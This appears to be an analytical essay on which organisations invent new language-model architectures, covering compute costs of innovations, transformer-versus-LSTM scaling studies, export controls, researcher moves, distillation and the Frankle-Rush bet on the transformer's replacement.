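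The catalogue starts from two open-weight models that their developers described in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and includes their predecessors. Barnett listed the 36 pretraining innovations these developers used and looked up the paper that introduced each one. For each paper, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations for every model the inventors trained, including those trained only for comparison, and estimated the combined speed of the inventors' chips.

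Eight of the 36 innovations are architectural. The rest concern data, training methods, faster calculation and ways of spreading a training run over many chips. Barnett's appendix gives the sector and country of each inventor, and the papers themselves identify the organisations:

| Inventor | Innovation | Year | What it changes | Published experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Transformer | 2017 | The whole network | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
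| Google | SwiGLU | 2020 | Adds a gate to the feed-forward networks | 5.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Google | Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Groups of heads share keys and values | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeekMoE | 2024 | Uses smaller, more specialised experts | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek | Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Compresses stored keys and values | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Meta | Higher base frequency for rotary embedding | 2023 | Adapts position signals to longer texts | 1.0 × 10²² |
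| Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen | Rotary position embedding | 2021 | Marks position by rotating queries and keys | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| University of Edinburgh | RMSNorm | 2019 | Simplifies the rescaling of vectors | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |

Google has three of the eight, DeepSeek has two, and Meta, another Chinese company and a university have one each. OpenAI and Anthropic have none. OpenAI appears once in the whole list, for a training method that teaches a model to fill a gap in the middle of a text. Jerry Tworek, who later left OpenAI to look for something more fundamental, was one of the method's inventors. Academic groups produced seven of the 36 innovations, or 19%.

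A simple count gives Meta's entry, a change to one constant in the rotary scheme, as much weight as the transformer. Weighting each entry by its gains would raise Google's share far above three eighths.

The choice of models also affects the tally. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their designs secret, so the tally can't include innovations they use but don't publish. Their zeros show that they contributed little to the architecture of two open model families, which doesn't show that they invent little. Secrecy lowers Google's count too, but less, because Google published so much before it became cautious about publishing.

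Self-citation favours the companies that built the two models. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and one of those five is only DeepSeek's test of OpenAI's gap-filling method. Barnett accepts that self-citation probably makes the Chinese share too high. Including Llama favours Meta in the same way.

By contrast, the academic share, one eighth for architecture and one fifth overall, is too low as a measure of where the ideas came from. Barnett credits the paper that introduced the version in use and ignores the research behind it. The list therefore omits the Montreal attention paper and the 1991 mixture of experts. It also omits Google's 2017 version, because Barnett credits DeepSeek for mixture of experts.

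In an older tally, *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) identified 26 innovations with at least some industry involvement in the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023. They credited 14 to Google (not counting DeepMind), five to OpenAI and three to Meta. They left out purely academic work, so the tally doesn't measure universities' contribution. It also favours Google by counting the transformer and two of its variants separately.

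OpenAI does better on this list mainly because the list includes methods such as instruction tuning, which trains a finished model to follow requests. But the list also includes sparse attention, which Rewon Child and colleagues at OpenAI introduced for transformers in 2019. In their design, each token attends to about √n of the n tokens in a text. For 10,000 tokens, this means about 100 each, or a million pairs in total, compared with 50 million for full attention. OpenAI has therefore made at least one architectural invention of the kind DeepSeek is now known for, and its zero in Barnett's table partly reflects which models Barnett chose.

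Google comes first in both tallies, which use different rules and cover different models. This is good evidence that Google has the best public record of architectural invention. The order of the other companies depends too much on the sample to support a forecast.

### How much computing the inventors used

Of the eight architectural innovations, the transformer took the least computing. All the models in "Attention Is All You Need" took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. DeepSeek's published experiments on multi-head latent attention took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3,900 times as much.

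Eight Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, could repeat all the training in the transformer paper in three and a half hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $56. Repeating the latent-attention experiments would take the same chips about a year and a half and cost about $217,000.

Latent attention, the invention that took more computing to develop, had by far the smaller effect on training, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 1. An inventor can demonstrate a tenfold gain in a small experiment because the two designs give plainly different results. Latent attention saves memory, but DeepSeek also had to show that it didn't make the model worse. Ruling out a small loss of quality takes careful comparisons at close to the size of the intended product. Heavy use of computing can therefore mean that an invention's effect was modest and hard to measure.

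The experiments behind innovations have nevertheless used more computing over time. Leaving out innovations that needed almost no training, Barnett finds that computing per innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 3.4. Computing per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so spending per innovation roughly doubled each year. But the computing used to train notable models grew faster, by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Relative to those training runs, the experiments behind a typical innovation shrank by more than a third each year.

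Barnett also estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more arithmetic than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The estimate is also about half for researchers with only eight H100s, but this figure is less reliable because Barnett could estimate the speed of the hardware for only 23 of the innovations. Nine of the 11 that used the most arithmetic, including latent attention, have no hardware estimate, so the share of all 36 that was possible on eight H100s is probably smaller.

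All these figures are lower bounds on the computing the inventors used. Papers describe the experiments that worked and leave out most of those that failed. The transformer paper, for example, credits Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants". Barnett also excludes earlier research that the inventors relied on and most later tests at larger scale. Those tests can take far more computing than the invention did. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 500,000 times the total in the transformer paper.

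The missing experiments could matter more for recent work than for the transformer. If Google's team had kept ten of its eight-chip machines running at full speed for six months, it would have used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is over 300 times the published figure but less than a tenth of the published figure for latent attention, so the transformer would still have taken comparatively little computing to invent. For recent work, a group that needs ten failed attempts at 10²³ FLOP each uses 10²⁴ FLOP before it succeeds. Inventors could probably have managed with less computing if they had needed to economise, so the amount they used is probably more than the minimum.

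If Barnett's trends continue to 2028, the median innovation that needs substantial training will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. At the same assumed price and speed, that computation would cost about $1.4 million. Most university groups couldn't afford that for a single idea, but a well-funded start-up could.

### Testing the transformer against the LSTM

A cheap invention is of little use if only very expensive experiments can show that it is good. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether small experiments reveal the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, in a study first published in November 2025 and since revised. They trained both architectures at many sizes on the same web text, with transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

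Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on the best methods from just before the transformer. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, separately for each design. They then measured how the loss (the model's prediction error) fell as computing increased, after subtracting 1.9 for the error that no amount of training removes.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a remaining loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

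The gain increases because the transformer's fitted loss falls as C^(−0.093), faster than the LSTM's, which falls as C^(−0.067). By the formula in the first section, the gain grows as C^0.28, so every tenfold increase in computing multiplies it by about 1.9. The hypothetical example in that section used a similar exponent, 0.25.

These experiments compare the LSTM with a modern transformer, which includes several refinements made after 2017. To measure the effect of those refinements, Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" transformer without SwiGLU, rotary embedding, RMSNorm or the newer learning-rate schedule. The gains from these changes multiply to 3.55 when each is measured separately, but the changes together produced a gain of only 1.33. Dividing the total gain of 7.9 at the higher loss by 1.33 leaves a gain of about 5.9 for the original transformer.

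The gain from the refinements also grew little with scale, as the exponent improved only from 0.089 to 0.093. Taken literally, that difference would multiply the gain by about 2.7 over ten orders of magnitude, which is tiny compared with the growth in the transformer's own gain. Gundlach and colleagues also found that changing from simple gradient descent to the Adam family of training algorithms gave a gain of less than twofold, which did not clearly grow with scale.

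### How far to trust the extrapolation

It is easier to believe that the gain grows than to trust the exact numbers. The largest LSTM took about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train by the six-operations rule, so the figure for 2017 extends the trend by about two orders of magnitude. According to the published fit, the LSTM would reach the lower loss level of 2.5 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so even the gain of 29 seems to depend partly on extrapolation. The figure for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude and puts the gain from switching to transformers at 352, not counting a later improvement in how developers balanced model size against data.

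Small errors in an exponent become large when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they consider give a total gain of 3,360 at 2023 scale. If the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. The paper's estimates have also changed between versions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version, gives the transformer's gain at 2017 scale as 91 instead of 77.

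The choice of LSTM also matters. Gundlach and colleagues used a single layer because adding a second made the results worse at every size they tested. A second layer might still help a much larger network. Their LSTM also learned from only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens in a sequence. That was normal practice for LSTMs, but it may have hidden some of what a recurrent network could do. They say that engineers spent years learning to scale transformers and that a similar effort might improve the LSTM.

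There is some evidence that it would. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. In 672 training runs between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every amount of computing tested. xLSTM can train on many tokens at once, which the old LSTM couldn't do, and it has feed-forward layers like a transformer's.

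The researchers have a stake in the result, since one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM, and several work at a company that develops xLSTM. The transformer in the comparison follows the 2023 design of Llama 2, without a mixture of experts or a form of attention that needs less computing. Even so, the experiments are large and the code is public. The experiments suggest that the transformer's gain of 77 is a gain over the LSTMs of its time, and that a recurrent network doesn't have to keep falling further behind. They are weaker evidence on whether anyone in 2017 could have built such a network.

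A gain in the tens for 2017 is still a reasonable estimate, because different methods give similar figures. The translation results give 20 to 50, and *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analysed hundreds of published models, gives about 60. A separate study of speech recognition also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. The evidence for a gain of several hundred for 2023 is much weaker. Extending the same line to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would give a gain of about 5,000, but that figure deserves little weight.

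Forethought, a research organisation, objects to a different part of the analysis, in which Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains that grow with scale. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates are hard to reconcile because the larger gain appears at the smaller scale, but both contradict a constant twofold gain.

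If the higher estimate is right, mixture of experts meets the threshold for a fundamental advance and should not be classed as a refinement. Google's record would then include two fundamental advances from the same year, with Shazeer involved in both. Under the lower estimate, mixture of experts falls short of the threshold at 10²² FLOP but might meet it at larger scales.

### A cheap invention with an expensive payoff

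Barnett measures how much computing it took to develop an idea and finds that innovation needs little. Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much an idea helped someone who trained a model with it, and they conclude that most of the progress has depended on a lot of computing. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things.

The transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, which Google's eight chips could finish in minutes. According to the fitted curves, the LSTM would be ahead only below about 10¹³ FLOP, less than a single H100 does in a second. The transformer's inventors therefore didn't have to take a risk on a design that looked bad in small runs. But its advantage grew with scale, so most of the value went to organisations that could afford very large runs.

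A successor to the transformer may be harder to recognise than the transformer was, because it has to beat a heavily refined architecture rather than LSTMs that few people had tried to scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested several known innovations on two sizes of small language model. The innovations expected to depend on large amounts of computing made the smaller model worse and only matched the baseline in the larger one. These results suggest that limits on computing could delay the discovery of such ideas as well as their use, and Gundlach and colleagues draw the same lesson.

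Forethought also argues that cheaper computing helps groups with modest resources, because more of them can run experiments large enough to make a gain that grows with scale obvious. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built first version would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would soon notice. An advance that only a few companies could have recognised in 2023 might be within reach of a start-up a few years later, unless one of those companies finds it first.

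This evidence suggests that full-scale computing helps frontier laboratories more with adopting an architecture than with inventing one, though it would also matter for invention if the next advance looked unpromising at small scale. Google's advantage in 2017 was probably its people, who had worked on attention, mixture of experts and translation in the same company. The catalogue gives little reason to rank OpenAI or Anthropic above or below anyone else as inventors.

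The evidence is more favorable to Chinese developers. DeepSeek's two entries benefit from self-citation, but other companies, including Moonshot, have adopted its latent attention. The rotary embedding came from a company little known outside China, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, and is used in both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The most compute-intensive architectural invention in the catalogue took about a sixtieth of the computing that DeepSeek later used to train its larger V4 model. A shortage of chips may discourage long-term research, but it doesn't prevent laboratories from making inventions that need this amount of computing.

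Cost rarely prevents start-ups and universities from producing a first demonstration. The catalogue understates the universities' record because it omits the origins of attention and mixture of experts. But universities have typically contributed an early version that a company later developed into the standard form, so a rule that credits the first paper to present the final architecture would usually favour the company. The rising cost of experiments also favours well-funded start-ups over university groups.

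### Export controls

Barnett concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic innovation in China, because Chinese developers probably already have enough hardware for it. That seems right for most of the innovations in the catalogue. It is less certain for ideas whose value appears only in very large experiments, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* predicts the controls will affect more.

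Controls have a clearer effect on how much a country gains from an invention. Suppose one side has 100 times the computing of the other, the upper end of Lin Junyang's estimate of the American advantage. The fitted exponents imply that if both sides trained LSTMs, the remaining loss of the side with less computing would be 36% higher than the other's. If both switched to transformers, both would have better models, but the gap would widen to 53%.

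Inventors may also adapt to a shortage of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found so many algorithms that favour large runs because growing computing budgets created a need for them. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Chinese work on smaller caches and attention that needs less computing fits this idea, though most of it saves computing in running models rather than training them. If controls push Chinese research towards methods suited to small runs, they could make China less likely to invent something like the transformer without preventing other useful inventions.

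If a Chinese laboratory openly released an architecture whose advantage grew with scale, American companies would benefit more from it because they have far more chips. Export controls would then have strongly influenced who profited from the invention, even though they did little to prevent it.

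## Whether the inventor of an architecture keeps the lead

Google had more chips than its rivals when it published the transformer, and it still fell behind. OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after the paper appeared, and the much larger GPT-3 in 2020. Google also trained ever larger transformers, including PaLM in April 2022. At six operations per parameter per training token, PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, eight times as much as GPT-3. But Google still hadn't let the public talk to a model like that when OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later.

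虎嗅网's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) reports that Noam Shazeer pushed Google to release a chatbot called Meena, couldn't get approval and left in 2021 to co-found Character.AI. Google therefore lost its lead partly because it was cautious about releasing products. Keeping the transformer secret would have slowed OpenAI down, but Google might then have kept using it mainly for translation and search.

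The transformer's inventors didn't keep the lead either. Toews lists six start-ups they founded (Cohere, Character.AI, Adept, Inceptive, Essential AI and Sakana AI), and none has become a frontier laboratory. Three of the six lost leaders or researchers to companies with far more computing power. Amazon hired several of Adept's founders in 2024. The same year, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Shazeer and part of Character.AI's research team, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, in June 2026.

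### Google's losses in 2026

Shazeer stayed at Google for only two years. In June 2026 he moved to OpenAI to lead architecture research, including both new architectures and further development of the transformer, according to 智东西's *突发！谷歌Gemini联席负责人，被OpenAI挖了* (2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic two days later.

On 5 August Google reorganised its AI work. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the Gemini models. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering.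 Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power.

Google lost all three of Gemini's co-leaders, Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals, within seven weeks. Shazeer and Dean had also worked on the 2017 mixture-of-experts paper, as had Le. If Google's advantage as an inventor was its people, its past record is now a weaker guide to its future, and part of that record counts in OpenAI's favor. But one appointment shouldn't change a forecast much. The transformer had eight inventors, and Shazeer's best-known architectural work came from large teams at a company that gave them time and chips.

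The departures had no obvious effect on Google's position that autumn, when its Argon model came close to the best of its rivals. The people who left had probably done much of the work on Argon, so any damage would appear later. The lead in model quality also changes more often than architectures do. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reports that Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, before new models from Anthropic and OpenAI put Google behind again. Nobody has publicly traced those changes to a new fundamental architecture.

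### Papers and job moves

An architecture can spread when a laboratory publishes a paper, when researchers change employers, or when others copy a released model. The transformer spread mainly through publication, and Google has since made publishing harder. The April 2025 Financial Times report on Google DeepMind's six-month publication delay also said that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

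OpenAI needed a year to get from that paper to its first GPT model. A six-month delay would have given Google a head start of about a year and a half, and a company that recognized an idea's value could wait longer. If Google holds back its most valuable ideas, its publication of a paper such as *Nested Learning* suggests that nobody at Google considered the idea commercially important at the time. This evidence is weak, because *Nested Learning* came from Google Research and the report concerned Google DeepMind.

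Companies have less control over whether researchers leave for competitors. Californian courts generally don't enforce clauses that forbid employees from joining a competitor, although trade-secret law still bars them from taking documents or code. Axios notes that the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running very large experiments. Someone who has seen an architecture work at full scale can save a new employer months of doubt about whether it will work, even without taking any code.

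Prosecutors have also alleged outright theft. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those charges concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres rather than a model's architecture.

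### What distillation copies

Copying an architecture is easy when the model is open-weight, but a customer of a closed model gets only its answers. Training another model on those answers is called distillation. If the closed model answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the copier adjusts the parameters θ of its own model to reduce

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts a text, except that another model wrote the text. The closed model's layers don't appear in the formula. If a transformer and a recurrent network gave identical answers, the copier would get identical training data and couldn't tell which network had produced it. Training on those answers doesn't change the architecture of the copier's own model.

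A model's outputs can reveal a few details of its design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out the length of the internal vectors in two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using token probabilities that OpenAI's service then provided. An outsider could also time a model on short and long texts to guess how its attention works, but the provider's other speed-ups would make the timings harder to interpret. Neither method comes close to recovering a new architecture.

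In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) describes billions of tokens extracted since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hide where requests come from. The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. The skills they list include software engineering, mathematics, creative writing and tool use, but not architecture.

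Some of the dates in the advisory don't fit. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among other models, to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but both American models still came out after mid-2025.

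When the White House made a similar claim in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. The investigation examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

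Even if entirely true, the accusations do little to weaken the Chinese record of architectural invention. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in May 2024, before the earliest date the agencies give for its campaign, and Moonshot built its linear attention on a published method. But the agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which could account for part of K3's high score. The score is therefore weaker evidence for K3's design. Moonshot's controlled comparisons don't have this problem, because every design learned from the same data.

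Distillation can shrink an inventor's lead in quality even while the architecture stays secret. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, note that open-weight models often match the capabilities of closed ones in less than a year. The copying laboratory still has to pay to train and run a model on its own architecture, so the inventor would probably keep an advantage in price for longer than one in test scores.

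### How much private methods matter

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from methods that only its developer has. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, of which 122 came from ten major developers. They left out reasoning models, which use extra computing to think before answering. For each model they took the training compute C and the score y on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, corrected for guessing. Then they fitted this equation:

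ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

The left side of the equation is the log-odds of a correct answer. On the right, δ depends on the release period and captures progress that all developers share, ν is a fixed bonus for each developer, and ε is the remainder for each model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%.

Computing explains 32% of the variation among all 809 models. The developer explains 14 to 18% in the broadest samples, and up to 34% when Mertens and colleagues separate the major developers' larger models from their smaller ones. At the frontier, computing matters much more. They break down the improvement from Llama 2 70B, the best model in the early part of the data, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part:

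| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| The individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, from a score of 30.2% to 84.6% | +2.5 |

They conclude that computing power accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that a company or country is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to it.

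The exact share depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI hasn't published. The study's figure, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from a website's estimates. Kaplan has said that public estimates for Anthropic's models are typically too high, and the same could be true here. If the estimate were ten times too high and the other coefficients stayed the same, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9, and the odd penalty for the individual model would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5. Compute would still be the largest factor, as it was when Mertens and colleagues left out all the models with such estimates.

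A developer's bonus includes the effects of better data, fine-tuning, engineering and the use of other models as teachers, as well as any secret architecture. By this measure, Microsoft is about 60 times as compute-efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient, the lowest of the ten. Yet DeepSeek invented two of the eight architectural parts in Barnett's catalogue, while Microsoft's Phi models are fairly ordinary transformers, known mainly for their carefully chosen and machine-written training texts.

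Another problem is that Nvidia's bonus, also about 60, may overstate the company's efficiency. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B model by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The study's estimate of Minitron's training compute, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, seems to cover only this last stage and leave out the training of the larger model.

The estimates for the closed companies are too imprecise to use. The published coefficients imply a multiple of about 10 for OpenAI, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 550, and Anthropic's is nearly as wide. The equation would also be poor at detecting a new architecture, because it gives each developer a single bonus for the whole period. A design introduced halfway through would count mostly as a feature of individual models. Individual models already vary so much in efficiency that one unexpectedly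 good model is poor evidence of a secret design. Among the major developers, a model at the 90th percentile turned computing into test performance 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for developer and release period.

The study covers a period in which, as far as outsiders know, every leading model was a refined transformer. Its finding that computing power determines who leads may not hold if one company has sole use of a much better architecture. By the study's coefficients, a thirtyfold gain in efficiency would raise a score from 50% to 76% with no additional computing. A company with such a gain could stay ahead of rivals with several times its computing power until they learned how the architecture worked.

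### Architectures that outsiders can't see

A closed laboratory may already be using the next fundamental architecture. The public record, like Barnett's catalogue, overrepresents organisations that publish, so a forecaster who extrapolates from it is partly predicting which organisations will publish papers.

The usual reply is that so many researchers change jobs that nobody could keep an important architecture secret for long. Suppose 30 people understand a secret design and each has a 5% chance per year of taking it to a rival. The chance that no rival has it is 0.95³⁰, or 21%, after one year and about 5% after two. If only five people understand it, the chance after two years is still 60%. A full-scale training run probably requires more than five people to understand the design, so long exclusive use seems unlikely.

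Researchers who change jobs can take a secret to a rival without making it public. If a researcher took an idea from Google to OpenAI, both companies might use it and neither might publish it. Job moves are therefore better evidence that an inventor will lose its exclusive advantage than that forecasters will learn who the inventor was.

Few documented cases show how long outsiders took to learn a laboratory's unpublished methods, and none involves an architecture as important as the transformer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and leaked reports that it was a mixture of experts, an already known method, spread about eleven months later. The delay was short for reasoning models, which are distinguished by their training method rather than their architecture. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek published a method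 with similar results four months later.

Character.AI offers a closer architectural parallel. In June 2024, Shazeer's company revealed in a blog post that its chatbot's layers shared stored keys and values, a technique academic researchers had published only a month earlier. The company had evidently developed it privately, but didn't say when. It also revealed that only one layer in six used full attention, while the others mostly used a window of 1,024 tokens. Google's Gemma 3 had the same ratio and window nine months later, after Shazeer had returned to Google. Google's engineers could have got the design from him, from the blog post or from their own experiments, and outsiders can't tell which.

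An invention can stay secret for decades when staff don't move to competitors, as happened in cryptography. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of what became the RSA encryption method in 1973. Three academics at MIT reinvented it in 1977, and GCHQ disclosed Cocks's work only in 1997. AI companies leak much more than an intelligence agency does, but a forecasting question about the next architecture could still resolve in favor of the first group to publish it rather than the first to invent it.

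Asking which laboratory publishes an architecture first avoids this problem, but lowers the chances of OpenAI and Anthropic for reasons unrelated to their ability. Asking which laboratory uses it first is closer to what most people want to know, but requires a waiting period. If the question covers inventions up to the end of 2030, for example, the judges could wait until 2033 to name a winner, and allow for the possibility that some company was already using the winning architecture in 2026.

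## Forecasts about what would replace the transformer

Few forecasters have tried to name the inventor of the next architecture. Most have predicted whether anything would replace the transformer by a given date, which is an easier question. The best-known example is a 2022 bet between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most benchmarked language tasks, and Rush bet that it would not.

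### Why each side took the bet

Rush, then at Cornell Tech and Hugging Face, gave his reasons in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he concluded that the core had hardly changed. Code from 2017 was still close to what people were using, and the progress had come from data, pretraining and extensions. He wondered whether the next five years would go the same way. He was also interested in S4, a state-space model that preceded Mamba, and wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, who worked on it in a laboratory with a fairly small budget, could invent something radically new.

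By October 2022 Rush expected to lose the wager. Organisations that train very large models have to collect chips and build systems years ahead, he said, so they avoid major changes even when a better architecture may exist. Chip makers then fit their hardware to the transformer, which makes alternatives harder to explore. He agreed with his host that cheaper training would improve his chances, and called the wager as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. Rush wins only if somebody trains an alternative well enough to top the benchmarks, so he would lose even if Gu invented a better architecture but nobody paid for the large training run.

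Frankle was chief scientist of MosaicML, a start-up that trained models for other companies. In the *Jonathan Frankle* episode of Gradient Dissent, he argued mainly from history, noting that convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, had lasted a very long time, and so had recurrent networks. He also said that good design ideas are rare and that MosaicML's customers almost never asked for a vision transformer.

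The image example is weaker than it sounds because the wager concerns which architecture gets the best results, not which is used most. Vision transformers already ranked first on ImageNet in 2021, according to the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Under similar terms, the convolutional network would have counted as replaced while most of Frankle's customers were still using it.

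Frankle also thought there was no reason to replace attention, because it was so effective and took so little computation compared with the feed-forward layers. That was true for the lengths of text used at the time. In a standard transformer whose vectors have d numbers, attending over a text of n tokens takes about nd multiplications per token in each layer, and the rest of the layer takes about 12d², a ratio of n/(12d). With d at 4,096, a common value for models of 7 billion parameters, attention adds about 4% to the computation for a text of 2,048 tokens. For a million tokens, it takes about 20 times as much computation as the rest of the layer. Developers therefore had more reason to change attention as they sought to handle longer texts.

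Frankle was also cautious for a more practical reason: he said on the podcast Latent Space in May 2023 that MosaicML had often been disappointed by papers that looked promising until his team implemented them. The company therefore kept ordinary attention even in a model that accepted 65,000 tokens. Frankle said he couldn't wait to collect on his bet with Rush. When the hosts asked what would replace the transformer if he lost, he said that if he knew, he would be working on it.

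### What counts as "Transformer-like"

With weeks left before the deadline, Frankle is very likely to win. The highest-scoring models come from companies that disclose little about their designs, but nothing public suggests that any of them has abandoned attention. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest model known to use linear attention in most of its layers, came third on Artificial Analysis's index in July. To win, Rush would need either a surprising disclosure or both a hybrid in first place and a very strict reading of the terms.

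The terms of the bet allow such an argument. Frankle's colleague Abhinav Venigalla said on Latent Space that much depended on what counts as attention. Frankle answered, half-jokingly, that even a plain feed-forward network could pass for a transformer with very simple attention. Rush noted that Google's image generator Imagen was mostly a language transformer with a diffusion model on top, and said he would have to ask Frankle whether a diffusion model built from transformer blocks counted.

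A mixture-of-experts model seems to count as a transformer under the wager as long as its experts are transformers. In the comments on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that follows the wager, a trader reported that Rush gave this answer when asked. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which mixes Mamba layers with attention, but the comments include no ruling from either party.

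Other questions have tried to specify in advance what counts as a transformer. In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model qualifies if attention layers move most of the information between tokens, and linear attention counts as attention. Kimi K3 easily qualifies. A model made entirely of linear attention would too, though many researchers would call it a successor to the transformer. A rule that required ordinary attention in most layers would exclude both K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. A forecaster who predicted the designs of 2027 perfectly could therefore still lose money by misjudging which rule the judge prefers.

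### Why the markets disagree

Manifold and Metaculus both host public forecasts of almost the same event. Manifold's traders bet play money, and the price of a share gives the probability. Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities without staking anything. In early November 2026, they gave the transformer a 98% chance of still leading on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The latest available figure from Manifold's market on the wager is 64%, from April.

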